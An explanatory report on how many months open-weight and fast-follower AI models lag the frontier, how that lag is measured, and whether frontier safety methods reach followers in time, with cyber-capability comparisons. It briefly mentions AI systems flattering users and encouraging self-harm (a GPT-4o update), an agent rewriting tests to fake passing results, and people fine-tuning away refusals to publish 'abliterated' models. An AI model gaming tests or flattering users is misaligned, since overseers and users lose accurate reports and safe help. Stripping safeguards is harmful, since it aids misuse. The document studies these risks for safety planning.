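# How far open-weight and fast-follower AI models trail the frontier, and when they need safety methods of their own

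## The choice between adapting frontier safety methods and designing for followers

The *frontier developers* are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models at any given time. Other developers, the followers, reach the same level of capability some months later, and many of them publish their models for anyone to download. The *lag* is the delay between a frontier model first reaching a level of capability and a follower's model reaching it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months for open models. People who fund or plan safety research have to decide how to use those months. The lag may be long enough to test a safety method at the frontier and then make it cheap enough for everyone else. If it isn't, followers need methods designed for their own circumstances from the start.

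*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple economic reason to expect a lag. Developers who spend more on computation get better models, and the performance a given budget buys rises over time because chips get cheaper and training algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. If a dangerous capability requires a fixed level of performance, the biggest spender reaches it first, and a smaller spender reaches it once the smaller budget buys that performance. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a critical period for preparing defences. They also note that a leader can shorten this period by publishing a model's parameters, which spares everyone else the investment.

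### What a company gives up when it releases weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it generates its output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so the models are not open source, though people often call them that. (Some of the contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.) Access ranges from a system that a company keeps for internal use to a release of weights, data and code together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the important boundary at the download, before which the developer keeps some operational control.

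When a company serves a model only through its own website or API, it keeps the weights on machines it controls and handles every request. It can verify customers, filter questions and answers, monitor for abuse, close accounts and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show why this control matters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month from one repository alone. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have recalled the existing copies, and the correction would have reached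 only those who chose to install it.

A person who downloads a model also has more control over it than a customer who uses a hosted one. Filters are separate programs that run beside the model, so whoever runs the model can leave them out. Refusals trained into the weights are only a little harder to remove, because a user can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing. Some companies sell fine-tuning for their hosted models, and customers have used it to override safety training there too, but the company can end that service. A company that keeps a model's weights closed can also release them later, but it can't undo a release.

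### Three kinds of laggard

A *laggard* here is any developer behind the frontier. There are three kinds, and each controls different things. An *open-weight developer* trains a model and publishes its weights. A *closed fast follower* trains a model that matches the frontier of some months ago and keeps the weights private. A *modifier* adapts a model that someone else has published instead of training one from scratch.

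| | Original training data | Further training | Filters and monitoring | Withdrawal of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer | Yes | Yes, but others can train it again after release | Only on copies it hosts itself | No, once the weights are out |
| Closed fast follower | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modifier | No | Yes | Yes, on its own copies | Only copies it has not passed on |

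A closed fast follower can control its model in all the ways a frontier developer can. It mainly lacks money, staff and access to a stronger model. A safety method that reaches it late can still help, because the follower can add it to a model already in service.

For an open-weight developer, nearly everything depends on what it does before release and how it releases the model. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI gave broader access through an interface, and it published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Before it released the weights, Z.AI had the controls of a closed developer. OpenAI, likewise, is a frontier developer with its main models and an open-weight developer with gpt-oss, so these categories apply better to particular models than to companies.

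Modifiers are the most mixed group. Tse and colleagues sort the people downstream of a release by resources. Ordinary users do not change the weights and rely on published tricks. Skilled developers fine-tune on a single machine with public tools, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and a few well-resourced actors have data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. The interaction between these groups matters most, because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who could never have done the work themselves. Something like this happened after the release of gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts hundreds of "abliterated" versions, from which modifiers had removed the refusals. Many other modifiers mean no harm, such as a hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork. European law places few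 duties on most modifiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier takes on the legal duties of a model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training, and very little fine-tuning comes near that.

### Safeguards against misuse, and alignment

"Safety method" can refer to either safeguards or alignment, and the difference matters a good deal here. It is close to the distinction Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) draw in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* between preventing misuse and preventing malfunctions. A *safeguard* prevents people from using a model for harm. For example, a classifier can read each answer before the user sees it and block instructions for making a pathogen. *Alignment* means making the model itself pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody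 is watching. For example, developers can train a programming agent to report when its code fails a test instead of quietly rewriting the test.

Safeguards and alignment transfer differently because users have more reason to remove safeguards. A safeguard blocks something a user is asking for, so if the user holds the weights, it has to survive their deliberate attempts to remove it. Alignment mostly protects the person running the model. If a software firm's agent fakes test results, the firm is the first to be harmed, so it has every reason to keep the alignment training it inherited and to add more if it can afford to. The main obstacles to alignment are therefore likely to be cost, lack of skill and accidents, with sabotage a lesser worry.

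Accidental damage is a real obstacle, though. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training, so the hospital cannot assume that the model it ends up running is as safe as the one it downloaded. The two properties also cannot be fully separated inside a model. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Someone who only wants to remove some refusals may end up with an agent that also behaves worse in other ways.

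Much of the writing on open-weight risk covers only misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They may well be right, but that only compares the two kinds of release, and a follower's model could still need alignment work as much as a frontier model does.

### Two strategies

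One strategy is to test a safety method at the frontier and then make it cheap enough for followers to use. Its main attraction is that researchers can find out whether the method holds up on a model dangerous enough to matter, because, for the economic reasons above, dangerous capabilities appear first in the biggest spenders' models. Frontier developers can also afford a few failed attempts, so followers get a method that has already worked.

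A safety method can depend on things that only its first users have. Tse and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted an earlier risk framework, written for frontier models in general, to open-weight models. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on checking customers' identities, restricting the interface's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model runs. These measures all require the developer to sit between the user and the model, so making them cheaper would not help an open-weight developer.

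The other strategy is to design for the laggard from the start, taking the small budget, the missing interface and the hostile fine-tuning as given. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is a method of this sort: it acts before the weights exist, and further training cannot reawaken knowledge that the model never acquired, although a user can still supply the missing information from outside. Here there is no wait for a cheap version. But the designers may have to work on models too weak to show the problem they are trying to solve, and if an affordable version of a better frontier method was going to arrive anyway, they have spent scarce research time on a substitute. (There is also a dispute about how much followers' models matter while stronger systems can defend against them.)

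Researchers call the extra cost of building an aligned system, compared with an unaligned one, the *alignment tax*. Wiktionary's earliest quotation for the term comes from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano posted the slides that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and Rohin Shah, in a comment there, glosses the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". The Effective Altruism Forum's *Alignment tax* entry summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax: getting developers to bear it, by persuasion or by coordination among them, or reducing it by improving the algorithms. Adapting a frontier method so that followers need fewer resources to use it is an example of the second approach.

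An early measurement suggests that a safety method can reduce the performance of weaker models without reducing that of stronger ones. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) gave models a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, then tested them on two Python programming evaluations. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt than without it, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. The models are old and the method is very simple, so the exact numbers mean little now.

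On this view, a developer might be willing to accept the tax. By 2025 some researchers had begun to doubt that this was the right case to plan for. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, complained that people thinking about safety often picture a responsible developer with a substantial lead. Shlegeris asked what could be done at a company that professes concern about the risk but does little about it, and recommended low-budget research that outsiders can export to such a company. Shlegeris was writing about careless companies that lead the field or are level with the leader, but the recommendation also applies to followers, which may be short of both money and caution.

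### The timing rule

Whether the frontier-first strategy can work for a given method is partly a matter of arithmetic. Start the clock on the day a frontier model first crosses the *hazard threshold*, the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need the method. Three quantities then matter:

- L is the lag, so the laggard's model crosses the threshold at time L.
- H is the *head start*, which is how long before the clock started the method already worked at the frontier. It is negative if the method came afterwards.
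- T is the *transfer time*, from the method first working at the frontier to a version that a laggard can afford and run.

The method first worked at time −H, so the laggard's version is ready at T − H. It arrives in time if T − H is no greater than L, or in other words if

T ≤ L + H.

In an invented example, a method first works at the frontier on 1 January, and a frontier model crosses the threshold on 1 April, which gives a head start of 3 months. The lag is 6 months, so the laggard's model crosses on 1 October. The transfer takes 12 months, so the affordable version is ready on the following 1 January. The method arrives 3 months late because the transfer takes 3 months longer than the lag and head start combined. Finishing the adaptation in 9 months or starting the frontier work 3 months sooner would have closed the gap. If the method had first worked 2 months after the frontier model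 crossed the threshold, with the same lag and transfer time, it would have been 8 months late.

The effect of the 3-month delay depends on whether the laggard's model is closed or open-weight. A closed fast follower runs an under-protected model from October to January and then installs the method. If an open-weight developer published its model in October, the copies already downloaded will never have the method unless the people who hold them choose to add it. Some methods are needed even earlier, such as a filter on training data, which has to be ready before training begins. If the laggard's training takes 4 months, the filter is needed by 1 June and arrives 7 months late.

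Tse and colleagues argue that the capability threshold for counting a model as dangerous should also be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody monitors their use and many more people can alter them. Suppose the frontier passed that lower threshold 2 months earlier, on 1 February. The lag is still 6 months, but the head start shrinks from 3 months to 1, and the same method is now 5 months late.

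The published idea closest to this rule is the "adaptation buffer" that the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the limited period in which we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. It begins when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Toner thought in 2025 that it had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. She would use the time mostly to improve society's defences, such as disease monitoring and security for critical infrastructure, and she sets aside the danger of AI systems escaping human control. Her two ways of lengthening the buffer still apply to this rule. Limited delays to the spread of a capability add to L, and earlier forecasts make a larger H possible, provided someone acts on them. Toner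 also warns that the buffer could be too short if progress is very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable. Such a technique would shorten the lag after people had already made plans based on it.

The rule assumes that the follower has what the method needs. A classifier that screens a model's answers requires control of the interface, and other methods require a helper model stronger than the one being supervised, which a follower may have no way to get. In such cases the follower needs a different method. Calling the transfer time infinite would wrongly suggest that the remedy is to work faster.

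The laggard must also choose to use the method. That choice depends partly on price and convenience, since a busy company will drop a measure that gets in the way of other people's work. Modifiers may not want the method at all. The people who made the abliterated versions of gpt-oss would not have kept its refusals at any price, because their aim was to remove them.

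## Calculating the lag from release dates and test scores

The lag is the number of days between the release of the first closed model to reach a chosen score on a test and the release of the first open-weight model to reach that score. The choice of test and score can change the result several-fold.

The calculated lag can depend heavily on the choice of test, as it does for DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that follows open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, pairs DeepSeek V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and gives a lag of 9.8 months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into its own scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to reach DeepSeek V3's ECI score of 133.13, and it came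 out only 3.4 months before DeepSeek V3.

The lag also depends on which dates are used. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so a lag counted from the announcement is almost four months longer. For an open-weight model, the sensible date is the day people could first download the weights, because the developer loses control of the model then.

### A worked example with Kimi K2.6

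The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scores 151.60 on Epoch AI's ECI. The first closed model to score higher was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.45. The best closed model before it, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.21. The closed frontier therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level 153 days, or about 5 months, before Kimi K2.6 came out. People often say loosely that a model like Kimi K2.6 "matches" Gemini 3 Pro, although it scores nearly 2 points lower.

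Kimi K2.6 was also the first open model to pass 150, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5. (Z.AI's GLM-5.1 had missed it by 0.06 points two weeks earlier.) OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which makes the lag 256 days, or about 8.4 months. Both figures are right, because they are lags at different scores. The same calculation works for any other score in the data, which runs to late May 2026:

| ECI score | First closed model to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it | Lag |
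|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 286 days (9.4 months) |
| 148 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 231 days (7.6 months) |
| 149 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 243 days (8.0 months) |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 256 days (8.4 months) |
| 151 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 153 days (5.0 months) |
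| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | None by 28 May 2026 | At least 191 days |
| 155 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | None by 28 May 2026 | At least 112 days |

The five completed lags average 7.7 months, though they come from only three open models and are not five independent measurements.

The timing rule depends on the lag at the hazard threshold. If models became dangerous at a score of 150, safety researchers would have had 8.4 months before an open model reached that score, compared with 5 months if the threshold were 151. Nobody can place a hazard threshold that precisely, and the scores themselves are uncertain (Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3), so counting on the extra three months would be unwise.

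### Looking back and looking ahead

Kimi K2.6's 5-month lag is a backward-looking measure, the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches. A forward-looking measure would be how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. In late May 2026 that was GPT-5.5 Pro, with a score of 159.35, and only later releases could show when open models match it. People who plan safety research mostly need the forward-looking measure, because they worry about thresholds that followers have yet to cross.

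Estimating the forward-looking lag from only the closed models that open developers have matched so far tends to give too short an average. It leaves out the models they have yet to match, and those that take longest to match are left out longest. Suppose open developers need 4 months to match half of all new closed models and 12 months to match the other half, for a true average of 8 months. Eight months after a batch of closed releases, they have matched only the first half, so the estimate is 4 months.

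Something like this happened with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) tracked scores on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open model had matched o1's score there, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI had all released reasoning or coding models by then. An average of completed gaps calculated at that date would have excluded this one, however long it eventually lasted.

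One remedy is to assign each completed gap to the date of the open release. DeepSeek-R1 reached o1-preview's level on several benchmarks in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview appeared, so this counts as a lag for January 2025, not September 2024. This method treats every past month the same way as the current one, which makes comparisons over time fair, but the result is still backward-looking. For a forward-looking estimate, it is better to keep unfinished gaps in the data as minimum values, as in the last two rows of the table.

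A backward-looking lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro on two dates. When Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Lags measured on release day therefore make open models look closest to the frontier.

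The backward-looking and forward-looking lags would agree if the lag held steady. When it is changing, people have to extrapolate, and that can go badly wrong. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, fitted a line to the shrinking backward-looking lag on the Intelligence Index and extended it to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model three months behind.

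### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open ECI scores over time and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines. The average was 3.5 months, rounded to 3 in the headline, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The calculation covered only scores that both lines had reached, so it left out gaps that open models had not yet closed. It also counted an open model as caught up if its score was not significantly different statistically. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126.

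Epoch AI used a different procedure in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the last day on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. They treated the open model as having plausibly caught up with a past closed leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these samples. The lag between the two days averaged 4 months.

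The 5% rule is generous to open models. Suppose Kimi K2.6 passes it against Gemini 3 Pro but fails against GPT-5.2, which took the lead on 11 December 2025. The count then starts on 10 December, Gemini 3 Pro's last day in front, and Kimi K2.6's lag at release is 131 days instead of 153. Epoch AI reports that the average would rise from 4 months to 6 if the open model's own best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. I would be wrong to call either rule a mistake, since noisy scores make exact ties rare,

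 but anyone who plans with the 4-month figure should know how lenient it is.

In the same analysis, the gap in scores is 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about that much, and OpenAI took 8.5 months to get from one to the other. At OpenAI's pace, then, open models were more than 4 months behind. The rise from 3 months to 4 between the two analyses is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one five months, the methods differ, and 4 months is well inside the earlier confidence interval.

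Raschka used another scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and measured each open model's lag as the time between the release of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. Several flagship releases were roughly 2 to 6 months behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. On 3 December, the leading American open-weight model trailed the leading Chinese one by about 3 months, so the lag depends a good deal on which follower a safety method is for.

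These figures all leave out closed fast followers. The nearest substitute is a comparison by country. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

People disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras, choose new benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras is a small sample for a trend, and by the time an open model matches the first model of an era, the closed developers have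 released better ones. In 2026, a prominent advocate of open models judged in their newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap was holding steady at about 6 months.

### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so developers can train on them. Sometimes they do so by accident, because the questions turn up in training data from the web. Developers can also train for the test deliberately, and Cloutier and colleagues point out that it is easy to build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test. The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret, which makes both accidental and deliberate training harder.

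A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, suggests that the lag depends heavily on whether the benchmark is public. It set score thresholds, spaced 5 percentage points apart on most benchmarks, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each one. This gave about 110 lags. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

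On both sets of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The sets have no benchmarks in common, so the trend is probably real, but it conflicts with the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe. Comparisons with o1 may explain part of the disagreement. DeepSeek's updated R1 model caught up with o1-preview in May 2025 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, which include well-known public tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, but it fell short of o1 on WeirdML, whose tasks are private.

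The lags on other tests fall between the public and private figures. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, where the best scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. It estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking skills.

The private figure matters more for most safety purposes, because a hazard threshold concerns what a model can do on problems it has not practised. The lag on real work could be longer still. Large closed developers have more paying customers and learn from how those customers use their models, while smaller developers may concentrate on whatever the benchmarks measure. This is mostly speculation, but there are some signs of it. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic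 has built around it, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on the benchmarks they chose.

### Which way the errors push

Training towards public tests makes the measured lag too short, while several of the errors in the lag measured on private tests make it too long. People who run private tests want to keep their questions away from the model's developer, so they often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. These companies sometimes misconfigure a model in subtle ways that lower its scores. Closed developers have also had some access to tests that count as private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the owners of the ARC-AGI puzzles have to send them through the closed developers' interfaces. If this access raised closed models' scores, those models crossed the thresholds too early. Training towards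 tests may therefore not explain all of the difference between the public and private lags.

Luck also affects the measured lag, because the first model to cross a threshold has often scored a little above its real ability. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky early crossing, which makes the lag look longer.

The calculated lag is too short if nobody has tested the first closed model to reach a score, and too long if nobody has tested the first open one. Epoch AI warned that its October 2025 estimate probably overstated the current gap, because several recent open models had no ECI score. Its later data support this. One of the unscored models was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 25 July 2025, which eventually received a score of 145.81. Without it, the best open model on that day was the updated DeepSeek-R1, whose level OpenAI's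 o1 had reached 220 days earlier. Including the Qwen3 model shortens the lag to 100 days. The May 2026 estimate is also missing a recent model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had come out in April and had no score yet.

The last error is probably the most important for safety planning. All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but the developer has the model earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also estimate that Anthropic released Fable 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. If Fable 5.1 had the same delay, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would increase from 64 days to 178 when measured from the end of training. Some frontier models are never released publicly. Only people with access to an unreleased model can use the extra time, usually the developer's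 staff and a few invited testers. Outside researchers who need the public version have only the published lag.

### Where "about a year" came from

Many discussions of open models still assume a lag of about a year. The figure comes from a November 2024 report by Epoch AI, which analysed the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of models released since 2018. Ben Cottier, who led the work, told TIME that the best open model was on par with closed models "but with a lag of about one year". The leading example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024 and matched the first version of GPT-4, released about 16 months earlier.

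Later estimates of the lag for the same release are far shorter. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis rates it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which means the gap briefly closed. The 16-month figure measures how long closed models had been the only ones at GPT-4's level, while the 71-day figure measures how long closed models had been at the level Llama 3.1 405B reached. Closed models had improved rather little on GPT-4 in between, so a model that passed GPT-4 could come close to the frontier with a single release.

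Much of the apparent fall from a year to 3 months therefore comes from a change of method. Epoch AI's 3-month average even includes the GPT-4 period, because it starts in January 2023. But some of the fall is real. None of the completed lags in the table above reaches 10 months, and the private benchmarks, which give the longest recent estimates, put the lag at 8 to 10 months. One reason people still cite a lag of a year may be a separate Epoch AI finding from August 2025 that frontier performance reaches models small enough for consumer hardware within a year or less. That finding covers models that run on one good graphics card, and the best open-weight models need far more hardware.

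The difference changes the result of the timing rule. The method in the earlier invented example had a head start of 3 months and needed 12 months to transfer. It would reach followers 3 months early if the lag were a year, and just in time if the lag were 9 months, the middle of the private range. It would be 3 months late with Epoch AI's stricter figure of 6 months, and 5 months late with the 4-month headline figure.

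## Measuring the lag in dangerous capabilities

A general index averages many harmless abilities with dangerous ones, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. Followers catch up faster in some subjects than in others, so the warning time for a particular danger can be longer or shorter than the general lag.

GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released with open weights on 16 June 2026, is a good example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared it with three closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent:

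| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
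| SMT 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on mathematics and science questions, within the margin of error. But it scores little more than half as high at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

CAISI combines such scores using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The logistic function σ gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI fits one set of abilities to 15 benchmarks for its overall scale and a separate set to cyber benchmarks. On both scales, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves half the tasks of a given difficulty would solve 91% of them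 if it gained 400 points.

Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, a lag of 187 days, or about 6 months. In cyber skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, a lag of 131 days, or a little over 4 months. Anyone who had planned cyber safeguards around the overall lag would have had about two months less than they expected.

### The UK study of cyber skills

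In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of this lag. The paper compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

One is a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with at least three years' experience, and eight an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released 4 months before it. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released 5 months before it.

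The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish by itself. The range AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost 7 months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had been behind the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was more than 7 months.

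AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months combines two results for GLM-5.2, 4 months on the narrow tasks and 7 on the range, and isn't a margin of error. The 7-month figure is probably the better guide to what a model can do alone, and the 4-month figure to how much it can help someone who already knows how to put an attack together. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. When a model stalls on a range, AISI also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan.

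The gap seems to have narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI's internal tests found for open models released between January and September 2025. But in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar ones. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model could complete one and still fail against a well-guarded network.

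The lag also doesn't account for price. One full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus 4.5 run, an attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro. Where extra attempts help, a cheap open model could become dangerous before its score matches that of the closed model that first caused concern.

Later in July, the two institutes tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, on the same range. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. An open developer's model had therefore crossed the hazard threshold by July if that threshold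 is finishing the range at all, but Kimi K3 was still well short if it is finishing more often than not.

### Why the cyber estimates disagree

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That looks longer than the lag CAISI found for an older open model. The estimate uses a cyber version of the ECI, which *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, also from Epoch AI, describes as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, at 160. For closed models near that level, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). They warn that some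 of the scores rest on only a few tests.

Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Epoch AI counted back from October to March and April, whereas AISI and CAISI started from the day the open model came out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 launched to selected partners on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.AI released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, so the open release came at about the end of August. The first closed models above 160 came out in April, so the lag at release was 4 to 5 months, within AISI's range.

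The evidence so far doesn't show that followers are systematically faster or slower in cyber skills than in other subjects. Epoch AI's headline figures make the cyber lag longer than the general lag of 4 months, while CAISI's make it shorter. But Epoch AI's general figure uses the lenient statistical rule, and the stricter rule raises it to 6 months, about the same as the October cyber figure. CAISI's two-month difference comes from a single model, which CAISI judged to be probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, so the difference may reflect what Z.AI chose to work on more than any general pattern.

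Within cyber skills, however, the lag depends heavily on the type of task. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leaders. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the same pattern in the older GLM-5.2, which did best on short, bounded tasks and less well on long scenarios and open-ended research.

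### The lag in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete alone half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trend lines to METR's data and found open models about 4.4 months behind.

A lag in months and a ratio of task lengths are two forms of the same measurement. If the closed frontier's time horizon doubles every D months, and closed models manage tasks R times as long as open ones do, then

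lag = D × log₂ R.

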